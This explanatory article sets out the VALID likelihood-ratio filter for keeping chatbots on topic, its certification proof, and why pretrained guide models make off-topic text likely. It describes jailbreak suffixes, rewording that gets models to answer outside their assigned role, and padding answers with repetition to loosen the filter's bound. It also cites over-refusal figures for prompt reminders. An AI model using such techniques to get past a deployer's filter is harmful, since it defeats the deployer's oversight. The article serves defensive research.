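# Why pretrained language models find out-of-domain text likely, and what this does to likelihood-based domain filters

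## How a likelihood filter keeps a chatbot on topic

A likelihood filter is a safeguard for single-purpose chatbots, such as those that answer health questions or support one company's customers. Such a chatbot usually runs on a large language model, which has learned from a broad collection of web text and can write about almost anything. The filter uses a second, smaller language model to compute how probable each drafted answer is, and the system withholds answers that score too low. If the second model gives high probabilities only to text on permitted topics, the filter keeps the chatbot on topic, and a short proof turns the score into a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. A ready-made pretrained model does badly as the second model because its broad pretraining makes off-topic and harmful text probable as well.

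### The deployer's problem

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced a likelihood filter called VALID. The paper starts with the example of a national health service that offers its citizens a chatbot for simple health questions. The chatbot declines a user's request for help with tax fraud, but replies with a five-point plan when the user repeats the request with a string of odd characters at the end. Researchers have found strings that work with a wide range of requests, so users can share them.

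Deployers have practical reasons to keep a chatbot on topic. People who use a health bot as a free general assistant run up the deployer's costs. The law may require the deployer to validate the system, which is hard if it can talk about anything. The deployer's reputation is also at risk. In 2023 the press reported that a supermarket's AI meal planner had suggested a recipe that would create chlorine gas.

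Written instructions help, but they don't reliably keep a chatbot on topic. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 open-weight models system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives to a model) for 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked exam questions from unrelated fields. Llama-3.3 70B refused about 70% of the questions, but only 4% after another model reworded them to look like part of the assistant's job. The best closed models of 2025 did far better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both kinds and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 99%, while GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions and 63% of the disguised ones. Still, Lei and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient, and they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer outside their assigned role with a further rewording.

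Prompt-level fixes can also make a model reject legitimate questions. A reminder after each user message to follow the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, but it cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3 27B accepted from 74% to 37%.

All these figures describe attacks already tried, and the next attacker may try something else. Emde and colleagues note that users have got around many guardrails shortly after their release, and therefore want certification, meaning a mathematical proof that limits what a system can do whatever the input.

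### Likelihood and the likelihood ratio

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the system draws one. The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its likelihood is 0.01. The per-token likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which allows comparison between texts of different lengths. In this example it is the cube root of 0.01, or about 0.22.

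The likelihood of an answer shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.1, a 100-token answer has a likelihood of 10^-100. Even an ordinary answer can have a likelihood this low, because there are so many ways to fill 100 tokens that any one wording is rare. Likelihoods this small are meaningful only when compared with one another.

VALID uses two models. The general model, L, is the capable one that writes the answers. Its likelihood for an answer y to a prompt x is L(y|x). The guide, G, is a smaller model that only scores answers. Its likelihood for y is G(y), which does not depend on the prompt. The filter uses the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio L(y|x)/G(y), measured in bits.

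Before VALID, *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) used likelihood ratios to detect requests outside the scope of a task-oriented dialogue system. It divided a request's likelihood under a model of in-domain sentences by its likelihood under a background model trained on noised versions of the same sentences. This should cancel surface features that both models capture. In VALID, the model in the numerator also writes the answers, which makes a proof possible.

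### The VALID procedure

The name stands for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal. The deployer first sets a threshold k, in bits per token, and a maximum number of tries T. For each prompt x, the system then does the following.

1. L drafts an answer y, and the system counts its tokens, N.
2. The system computes log2 [L(y|x)/G(y)].
3. If the result is at most k·N, the system releases y.
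4. Otherwise the system discards y and L drafts again. After T failed tries the system abstains.

The two models and the rule together form a new system, M, and the guarantee is about M.

The test rejects answers that are probable under L but improbable under G, so a high probability under L counts against an answer. An answer that is improbable under both models passes, but this does little harm because L will hardly ever write it.

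The threshold grows with the length of the answer because the log ratio does too, even when the topic stays the same. If L gives each token c times the probability that G gives it, the log ratio for an answer of N tokens is N·log2 c. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with an L that gives 0.10 per token throughout and a G that gives 0.05 per token in-domain and 0.01 out-of-domain. The log ratio then grows by 1 bit per token for the in-domain answer and by 3.32 bits per token for the out-of-domain one. A filter with a fixed cut-off of 20 bits would refuse every in-domain answer longer than 20 tokens and release out-of-domain answers of up to six tokens. With a threshold of k·N, an answer of any length passes if its per-token likelihood under L is at most 2^k times its per-token likelihood under G.

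G scores the answer without the prompt because an attacker controls the prompt. The filter derives from a method in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) for stopping a model from reproducing a protected work in its training data. The method compares the model p with a "safe" model that never had access to the work, and requires that p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y|x) for every output y. The safe model would usually reproduce a long work only by chance, so p becomes nearly as unlikely to reproduce it.

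In that scheme the safe model reads the prompt. If a user pastes the protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will comply, so the condition doesn't restrict the output. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, and for copyright it probably is, since the user supplied the text. In a domain filter, the same behavior would let an attacker get around the filter by putting a tax-fraud plan into the prompt and asking the bot to repeat it. A guide model that read the prompt would rate the answer as highly probable. VALID prevents this by giving G only the answer, but G then lacks any context the prompt would have supplied.

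### Atomic and domain certificates

A guarantee against off-topic answers must specify which answers it covers. Emde and colleagues divide all possible token sequences into the target domain and everything else, part of which they designate as a forbidden set, F. They suggest that the deployer ask whether anyone would have a motive to elicit a given text, and whether it could harm anyone. A recipe for tax fraud clearly belongs in F. "The sky is blue" repeated three times is off-topic for a medical bot but can stay out of F, because nobody gains from it or is harmed by it. A love poem is a less clear case because it hurts no one, but users might ask for poems often enough to strain the deployer's computers, so the deployer may decide to forbid them.

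A system has an atomic certificate of ε_y for a single response y if, for every prompt x, the probability that it returns y is at most ε_y. This bound also covers jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

A system has a domain certificate of ε if every response in the forbidden set F has an atomic certificate of ε or less. This limit applies to each forbidden response separately. Adding up the atomic certificates would cap the chance of getting any forbidden response, but F grows exponentially with response length, and nobody can describe its boundary exactly. In practice, the deployer takes the largest atomic certificate in a finite test sample of out-of-domain responses.

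Emde and colleagues imagine a system that handles 10 requests per second, or about 315 million a year. They estimate that the system needs an ε of around 10^-9 if the deployer can tolerate one response from the out-of-domain sample per year.

### The theorem and its proof

The VALID theorem says that for every prompt x and every response y of N tokens,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

To prove it, fix a prompt and a response. Either the response fails the test in step 3 or it passes. If it fails, the system never releases it, so M(y|x) is zero and the inequality holds trivially. If it passes, the test itself says that log2 [L(y|x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, and therefore

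L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).

For any single try, the chance that the system reaches it and L then drafts y is at most L(y|x). There are at most T tries, so the total chance of releasing y is at most T · L(y|x), which is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same for every prompt, including adversarial ones. The deployer can compute it for any given response by running G once. The argument does not depend on how L produced the response.

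The factor T is a slight overestimate. Let φ be the probability that the filter rejects a draft for a given prompt. For a response that passes the test, the exact probability is M(y|x) = L(y|x) · (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ), and the system abstains with probability φ^T. This last factor in M(y|x) is also the expected number of drafts. If the filter rejects one draft in ten and T is 3, the system abstains once in a thousand requests and needs 1.11 drafts on average, while the certified limit is three times looser than with a single try. That difference is small because the limits themselves span dozens of powers of ten. Extra tries help only if L's drafts vary. At a sampling temperature near zero, L writes almost the same answer each time, so the filter keeps rejecting it.

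The cap on tries also keeps prompts with low acceptance rates from loosening VALID's bound, because VALID stops after T tries and returns nothing. *VA3* (2023), a paper on attacks against copyright filters, gives the corresponding bound for the method of Vyas and colleagues. That bound has a factor of 1/ν instead of T, where ν is the share of drafts the filter accepts for a given prompt, so a prompt with a very low acceptance rate loosens it.

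### A worked example

This example uses two 100-token answers, one in-domain and one out-of-domain, with the per-token likelihoods from Emde and colleagues' illustration, k = 2 and T = 1.

| | In-domain answer | Out-of-domain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token likelihood under L | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Per-token likelihood under G | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio per token | 1 bit | 3.32 bits |
| Log ratio for 100 tokens | 100 bits | 332 bits |
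| Threshold, k·N | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Decision | release | refuse |
| Probability under L alone | 10^-100 | 10^-100 |
| Certified limit for M | about 10^-70 | about 10^-140 |

L gives both answers the same probability, 10^-100, so the difference between their certified limits comes entirely from G. The limit for the out-of-domain answer is 2^200 × 0.01^100, which equals 0.04^100, or about 10^-140. The limit for the in-domain answer is 0.2^100, or about 10^-70. This is far above the probability L gives it, so the certificate does not restrict that answer.

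With the prompt in this example, the system returns the out-of-domain answer with probability zero, because the filter refuses it. The certified limit of 10^-140 applies to every other prompt an attacker might try. An attack on L alone looks for a prompt that makes the forbidden text as likely as possible, but against M, such a prompt makes the filter refuse by a wider margin. If the attacker tells L to repeat the text word for word and L's likelihood rises to 0.9 per token, the ratio rises to 6.5 bits per token. To get under the threshold, the attacker has to find a prompt that lowers L's likelihood to 0.04 per token. L then generates the answer with probability 0.04^100, or about 10^-140, which is the certified limit.

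Emde and colleagues make the same point with the sentence "The cow drinks milk." If the filter rejects this sentence as an answer to the question of what a cow drinks, it will also reject it after an instruction to repeat the sentence, because L is even more likely to produce it then. The filter may accept the sentence after the vaguer question of which animal drinks milk, where L would seldom produce those exact words. An attacker who writes a prompt that makes L more likely to produce the sentence therefore also makes the filter more likely to reject it, which limits the deployer's risk.

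### Setting the threshold and measuring the result

A lower k tightens every certified limit but makes the filter refuse more good answers. A deployer who can tolerate a risk of ε can choose k so that kN + log2 T + log2 G(y) is at most log2 ε for every response y in the test sample.

The forbidden response to which G gives the highest likelihood usually determines how high k can be, and this response is often short. Suppose G gives forbidden text a likelihood of 0.01 per token, T is 1 and the target is 10^-9. With a ten-token forbidden answer, k can be as high as 3.65. With a five-token answer, k can be at most 0.66, and the filter would then refuse the in-domain answer from the worked example, which is at 1 bit per token. Emde and colleagues focused on answers of at least ten tokens when they applied the filter to medical questions, because the topic of very short answers is often ambiguous.

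One of the three main measures researchers use to judge a filter and its guide is the false rejection rate, the share of in-domain answers that the filter refuses. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the VALID procedure but changed the guide in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, and they call this measure the false positive rate. It depends on k, so anyone comparing two filters has to report how k was chosen. Emde and colleagues often set k so that the rate is 10%. Zhang and colleagues choose the k that maximises the share of out-of-domain answers refused minus the share of in-domain answers refused.

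AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-domain answer has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen in-domain one. It does not depend on k. In VALID, the rejection score is the log ratio per token. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, in-domain answers tend to have the higher scores, so the filter tends to refuse permitted answers first.

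The constriction ratio measures how much the certificate adds for a given response. It is the limit one can certify for L alone, divided by the limit for M. The only limit anyone can prove for L alone is the trivial one of 1, so Emde and colleagues instead use the probability L gives to the response under an ordinary prompt. This understates the gain, since a hostile prompt could push L's probability much higher. In the worked example, the ratio for the out-of-domain answer is 10^-100 divided by 10^-140, or about 10^40, and researchers usually report the exponent, 40. For the in-domain answer the exponent is about −30, which is desirable because the filter should not constrict permitted answers.

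A guide that ranks every answer correctly but by tiny margins would have a perfect AUC and almost no constriction, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. With a single try, the logarithm of the constriction ratio equals the answer's length times the distance between its score and k. In the example, the distance is 1.32 bits per token, so a 100-token answer gives 132 bits, or a ratio of about 10^40. Longer answers produce larger ratios at the same distance, so a median constriction ratio partly reflects the length of the test answers.

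### What the guide has to do

The theorem holds for any guide, even a poor one, so whether the limit is useful depends on the guide. Zhang and colleagues point out that the limit is proportional to G(y), and that G must therefore give forbidden responses a low likelihood while keeping the likelihood of permitted ones high.

G must give forbidden answers low likelihood and permitted answers high likelihood. If G gives a forbidden answer a likelihood above 2^-k per token, which is 0.25 when k is 2, the certified limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. If G gives permitted answers too little likelihood, the deployer has to raise k to let them through, which also loosens the limit for every forbidden answer. Emde and colleagues describe the ideal as an oracle that gives high likelihood to in-domain text and a likelihood of exactly zero to everything in F. Using that oracle as G would make every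 certified limit on F zero. No one has such a model, so G is an approximation to it.

In their medical tests, Emde and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter L with a 184-million-parameter guide. They found that a guide can be poor at the chatbot's task and still support meaningful certificates, provided it separates permitted from forbidden text. They trained their guide from random weights on in-domain text only, so that it never learned from the kind of text it has to score low.

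## Why broad pretraining makes out-of-domain text likely

Pretraining teaches a guide model to predict almost every kind of text, including much of what a deployer wants to forbid. Nothing in this training lowers the likelihood of one topic relative to another.

### The training objective

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make a large corpus as likely as possible. In practice, this means minimising the average surprisal of the texts in the corpus. The surprisal of a text y is −log2 p(y) bits, so a text with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a less probable text has a higher surprisal.

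The corpus mixes many domains, such as medical advice, tax law, cookery and football reports. Suppose domain d makes up a share π_d of the texts, and its texts follow a distribution p_d. The average loss over the corpus is then the sum over domains of π_d times the average loss on texts from p_d. Each term falls when the model predicts its domain better. Giving a high likelihood to texts about tax law doesn't raise any term, because the objective contains no examples of text that the model should find unlikely.

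The only constraint is that the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so a model has to divide its probability among domains. A model that covers a thousand equally common domains gives each a thousandth of its probability, which divides the likelihood of any text by at most a thousand, whatever its length. The likelihood of a whole answer is already so small that another factor of a thousand makes little difference.

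### What a small share of the corpus costs

This argument can be made exact for a model that fits its corpus perfectly. The likelihood of a text under such a model is the weighted sum of its likelihoods in the separate domains:

p(y) = Σ_d π_d · p_d(y).

No term in the sum is negative, so p(y) is at least as large as any one of them, π_d · p_d(y). Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the mixture bound:

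−log2 p(y) ≤ −log2 p_d(y) + log2(1/π_d).

The first term on the right is the text's negative log-likelihood under a perfect specialist, a model of domain d alone. The second term is the most that the domain's rarity can add under the broad model. It is added once for the whole response, so its contribution per token shrinks as the response gets longer.

| Share of the corpus | Largest extra cost, whole response | Per token, over 200 tokens |
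|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.05 bits |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | 0.10 bits |

If the forbidden domain makes up 0.1% of the corpus, the broad model's per-token likelihood for a 200-token response is at least 96% of the specialist's. A useful guide needs a far larger gap. In the worked example above, G gave permitted answers 0.05 per token and forbidden ones 0.01, a difference of 2.32 bits per token, or 464 bits over 200 tokens. For rarity alone to produce that difference, the forbidden domain would have to make up about 10^-140 of the corpus, so in practice the corpus would contain none of it.

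The broad model's extra loss is so small because the opening words of a text usually reveal its domain. The model's next prediction weights each domain in proportion to its share of the corpus times the probability of the tokens so far under that domain. Suppose that tax advice is 0.1% of the corpus, and that each token of an answer is twice as probable in tax advice as in the rest. The odds in favor of tax advice start at 1 to 999. They are about even after ten tokens and above 1,000 to 1 after twenty, and from then on the broad model predicts almost as well as the specialist. VALID hides the prompt from the guide, but the answer soon reveals the topic.

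Real models don't fit their corpora perfectly, so they can need more bits to encode a text than the bound allows. The training objective also penalizes errors on rare domains only weakly. If a model uses one extra bit per token on a domain that makes up 0.1% of the tokens, its average loss rises by only 0.001 bits per token. But over a 200-token answer, the extra bits add up to 200, about twenty times the 10 bits added by the domain's rarity. A pretrained model could therefore give some out-of-domain text a low likelihood because it learned that kind of text badly.

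How often a pretrained model fits a rare domain poorly depends on the model's size and on how much the domain has in common with others. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a domain that makes up 0.1% still has ten billion tokens, and a model can learn most of the grammar and much of the vocabulary of tax advice from other text. Poor fit is more plausible for obscure subjects than for the everyday ones that users are likely to ask a health bot about. A deployer can't rely on poor fit to filter out-of-domain text, because a better pretrained model would fit that text better.

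### Likelihood ranks texts by predictability

If a broad model predicts every domain about as well as a specialist would, something other than the topic must decide which texts get the highest likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, identify it with a standard identity. For texts Y drawn from any distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model p is

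E[log2 p(Y)] = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average number of bits needed to encode its texts with a perfect model of Q. It measures how unpredictable the texts themselves are. KL(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed because p differs from Q. The identity follows from writing log2 p(Y) as log2 Q(Y) − log2 [Q(Y)/p(Y)] and averaging both terms over texts drawn from Q.

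Averaged over the texts of domain d, the mixture bound limits the KL term to KL(p_d‖p) ≤ log2(1/π_d). When this term is small for every domain, a domain's average log-likelihood is close to minus its entropy, so likelihood ranks texts by how predictable they are.

This can invert a filter. Suppose, with invented figures, that medical answers have an entropy of 3 bits per token and make up 1% of the corpus, while standard contract clauses have 1.5 bits per token and make up 0.1%. For 200-token texts, the average negative log-likelihood is at most 3.03 bits per token for the medical answers and 1.55 for the contract clauses. A health bot that refused the texts with the lowest likelihood per token would refuse its medical answers first, although its model was trained on ten times as much medical text as contract text.

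Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem wrote about image models, where researchers first noticed this kind of inversion. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. A model trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST likewise gave higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits of MNIST. In each pair, the simpler set scored higher whichever set the model was trained on, as one would expect if entropy drives the inversion.

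A higher average log-likelihood for outside examples doesn't prove that most of them score higher than inside examples, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also require the difference in averages to be large relative to the spread of the scores. Let μ be that difference and σ² the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random outside example scores higher than a random inside one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ², which is 96% when μ is five times σ. They don't measure how large the entropy term is in practice, because entropy is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

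This explanation fits pretrained language models better than the image models it was written for. The image model was not trained on house numbers, so its KL term for them could be large, and the difference in entropy had to outweigh it. A language model trained on nearly everything has a small KL term for most subjects, so a smaller difference in entropy is enough to outweigh it.

### What a ratio of two models removes

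Entropy belongs to the text and not to the model, so it drops out when two models score the same text. For a model p and a second model r,

E[log2 p(Y) − log2 r(Y)] = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p).

The two H(Q) terms have opposite signs and cancel. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this is why likelihood-ratio methods had done well at detecting out-of-domain images.

VALID also uses a ratio, L(y|x)/G(y), so an answer gains no automatic advantage from being predictable. For answers that L generates in reply to a prompt x, the average log ratio equals KL(L(·|x)‖G), the average number of extra bits needed to encode an answer using G instead of L. The filter therefore measures how much worse G is than L at predicting L's answers. It separates topics only if this gap is much larger on forbidden topics than on permitted ones.

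This condition fails when G is pretrained, because G then predicts off-topic answers about as well as on-topic ones. The two KL terms are therefore similar, and their difference carries little information about the topic. Much of the remaining difference comes from the prompt, which L is conditioned on and G isn't. A question that almost determines its answer raises the answer's probability under L but not under G, so the ratio is high whether the question is about medicine or football. Cancelling the entropy removes one source of error, but it doesn't make G any worse at predicting off-topic answers than on-topic ones.

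The cancellation also does not strengthen the certificate, because the certified limit depends on G(y), not the ratio. Highly predictable forbidden text therefore gets a weak certificate or none, even if the filter makes good decisions.

### Typical sets

Researchers studying image models have proposed other explanations for high likelihood outside the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that the most probable single outcome may almost never occur. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, a run of 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. But there are so many sequences with 75 heads that one of them turns up in 9% of trials, while 100 heads almost never does. The sequences that do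 turn up form the typical set, and each has a negative log-probability close to the entropy.

On this view, house numbers are like the run of heads. The image model gives each of them a high likelihood, but they occupy so little of the space of possible images that it never samples one. Nalisnick and colleagues support this by noting that samples from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers. A Fashion-MNIST model gave an all-black image the highest likelihood of any image tested, but never produced one. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same gap between the typical set and the region of high likelihood.

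The remedy is to flag data whose likelihood is unusually high as well as data whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on batches of images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, their test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and it mistakenly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The test also failed clearly in some cases. For one model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihoods of pictures of letters matched those of the clothing almost perfectly, and the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images in each.

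Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical-set explanation requires house numbers to be possible but very rare draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution. If so, no method could separate the two sets perfectly, and an imperfect model could separate them better than a perfect one. They demonstrated this kind of reversal by treating one image model as the true distribution and training a second to imitate it. The imperfect copy detected celebrity faces with an AUC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the original. They also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the set with the run of 100 heads would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable.

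Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise another difficulty, which matters more for text. A typicality test compares the average negative log-likelihood of new data with the entropy of the permitted data. Outside data can pass this test if its lower entropy offsets its larger KL divergence from the model, because the two add up to its expected negative log-likelihood.

For a language model trained on nearly everything, the training distribution does overlap with out-of-domain text, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find implausible. The training distribution includes tax advice, and the model will write some if asked, so tax advice is unlike the run of heads. A two-sided test on such a model could catch unusually predictable text, such as one sentence repeated fifty times, but the model assigns about the same likelihood to an ordinary paragraph on tax as to one on asthma.

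### Generic features

Another explanation is that most of a likelihood score depends on things other than content. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides each input into a background part and a semantic part, and assumes that the two are independent. The likelihood of the input is then the product of the likelihoods of the two parts, and the background can dominate. In the paper's example for text, very common words such as "the" are the background, and the words that carry the meaning are the semantic part.

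"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" (Ren et al., 2019) describes a model trained on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood separated the old classes from the new with an AUC of only 0.626, because it depended heavily on the proportion of bases that were G or C, a general property of a genome. In a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels. Handwritten digits leave more of the picture black than clothes do, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the digits.

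Ren, Liu and colleagues cancelled the background by dividing the likelihood by the likelihood under a model trained on noised copies of the data. This raised the AUC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, from 0.095 to about 0.93 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria. Gangal and colleagues used the same approach for dialogue requests.

These gains are large for images, but they don't establish the background explanation, because a ratio also cancels the entropy term and so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's account predicts an improvement too. The method also assumes that both models capture the background equally well, which Serrà and colleagues (2019) list as a drawback in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. In VALID the two models can differ greatly in size, and the smaller one will usually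 be worse at ordinary grammar. The deployer can offset a constant difference by raising k, but a difference that varies between answers adds noise to the score.

The explanation applies fairly well to text, though Ren, Liu and colleagues ran no experiment on text. Grammar, punctuation and common words make up much of any English answer, and even a guide trained only on medical text learns to predict them. This limits how low the likelihood of off-topic English can fall under any guide. A pretrained guide also makes the semantic part more likely, because it has learned which words follow "offshore" in an article on tax.

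### Model misfit

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the high likelihood of out-of-domain data to errors in the model. We wouldn't expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 images, however many we drew, so a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero. Any likelihood above zero is an error, and they show that a small error is enough to make out-of-domain images likely under the model.

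Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million permitted items and gives zero probability to 10,000 outside items. Suppose also that a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the outside items and the other 99% evenly over the permitted ones. Each outside item then has a probability of 10^-6, and each permitted item has 0.99 × 10^-6. The model gives every outside item a higher probability than any permitted one, yet 99% of its samples are still permitted items. Its average loss on permitted items is only about 0.01 nats higher than the true distribution's 13.82. With 100 outside items, the same thing happens if the model gives them just 0.01% of its probability, which raises the loss by 0.0001 nats. Someone who checked only the model's samples or its loss on held-out data could easily miss this.

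Maximum likelihood training makes such errors more likely because it penalises a model severely for assigning too little probability to real data, but hardly at all for assigning some elsewhere. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple case in which a model too simple for its data also assigns probability to the gaps in the data, and gives its highest likelihood to a highly atypical value. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, attribute the inflated likelihoods mainly to optimisation, provided the model is flexible enough, and report that the problem is smaller in some more flexible image models.

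There is some direct evidence that better solutions exist and that ordinary training doesn't find them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained an image model with an added penalty on the likelihood of outside images, and its likelihoods for permitted images stayed high. The weak point of their argument is the assumption that permitted and outside images never overlap, which they admit can't be tested. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of the argument. If there were no overlap and the model were perfect, the KL term would be infinite and outside images would get a likelihood of zero. Researchers don't observe this, so the model's imperfect fit must play some part alongside entropy.

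Whether a high likelihood for out-of-domain text is a modeling error depends on how the guide was trained. If a guide trained from scratch on only permitted text gives a tax-fraud plan a high likelihood, that is the kind of error that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath describe. The same result from a guide pretrained on the web is not an error, because the web contains tax advice and descriptions of fraud. The guide models its training data correctly, but web text is the wrong target for a domain filter. Better pretraining would fit the model more closely to web text without making it a better guide.

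Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that, under mild conditions, no score computed from a single example can detect every kind of outside data, whichever guide produces it. For any such score, some outside distribution has exactly the same spread of scores as permitted data, so the score does no better than guessing at telling the two apart. A claim that a filter detects out-of-domain text therefore means little until the deployer specifies what the forbidden set contains.

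### Measurements on text

Two sets of experiments, from 2021 and 2022, tested likelihood directly on text. Their models are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence of which cases are hard than of how a current guide would score.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two ways of detecting out-of-domain text on 14 pairs of English datasets. In each pair, one dataset counted as permitted and the other as outside. Twelve pairs differed mainly in background features such as genre and style, for instance film reviews against reviews of local businesses. The other two differed in meaning, with some news or encyclopedia categories counting as permitted and the rest as outside. For each pair, they trained GPT-2, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters, further on the permitted text and scored test examples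 by per-token likelihood. They compared this with the confidence of a classifier trained on a task such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. They also ran both methods on test sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in language models. The table gives some of the AUC values.

| Permitted text | Outside text | Main difference | Likelihood | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
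| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs, many genres (MNLI) | background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Sentence pairs, many genres (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| News, 5 categories | News, other 36 categories | meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 |
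| Encyclopedia, 4 categories | Encyclopedia, other 10 | meaning | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same reviews, edited to reverse the verdict | meaning | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with a phrase repeated five times | background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs that differ by an antonym | meaning | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Likelihood did better than the classifier on 11 of the 12 background pairs but worse on both pairs that differed in meaning. A domain filter's task is closer to those two pairs, because the same general model writes every answer in much the same style, whether the question is about asthma or tax, and little except the subject separates permitted answers from forbidden ones. The news result somewhat overstates likelihood's weakness, because the news categories are hard to tell apart by any method. A word-count classifier trained on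 labelled examples of both categories reached only 0.720. On the encyclopedia pair, however, the same kind of classifier reached 0.996 and likelihood only 0.754, so likelihood missed much of the difference in wording between the categories.

The breadth of the training data seems to matter as well. The model trained further on SNLI, whose sentences mostly describe everyday scenes, detected MNLI, which covers many genres, with an AUC of 0.967. When the model was trained further on MNLI and tested on detecting SNLI, the AUC was only 0.757. The mixture argument predicts this difference, since a model of many genres should assign fairly high likelihood to one more. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

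The two lowest figures in the table show the effect of the entropy term. Both test sets are repetitive. One appends the words "and true is true" five times to a sentence, and the other pairs a sentence with a near copy of itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so GPT-2 assigned these odd examples a higher likelihood than the normal ones. Arora, Huang and He warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past a detector based on a language model.

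Dividing by a second likelihood doesn't fully remove this weakness. In the worked example for VALID, a 100-token forbidden answer had a log ratio of 332 bits, above the threshold of 200, so the filter refused it. Suppose an attacker gets L to add 100 tokens of repetition that both models predict almost perfectly. The log ratio stays near 332 bits, but the threshold rises to 400 and the answer passes. The theorem still holds for the longer answer, but the certified limit rises from 10^-140 to about 10^-80.

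*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether high perplexity, the inverse of per-token likelihood, signals unfamiliar material in summarisation and translation models. The summariser was a pretrained model trained further on BBC news. The perplexity of its own summaries separated BBC articles from informal Reddit stories with an AUC of 0.909 and from chat dialogues with an AUC of 0.851. For CNN and Daily Mail articles the AUC was 0.424, so the model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar publishers than about the BBC. One cause of misplaced confidence was that the summariser often responded to CNN articles with only a boilerplate notice that all images were copyrighted.

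Translation gave worse results. For an English–French model trained on a standard collection of translated text, the AUC was 0.343 for IT text such as computer manuals, 0.359 for subtitles, 0.363 for medical text and 0.392 for law. The highest AUC was 0.657, for translations of the Koran. The perplexities of in-domain and out-of-domain text overlapped almost completely.

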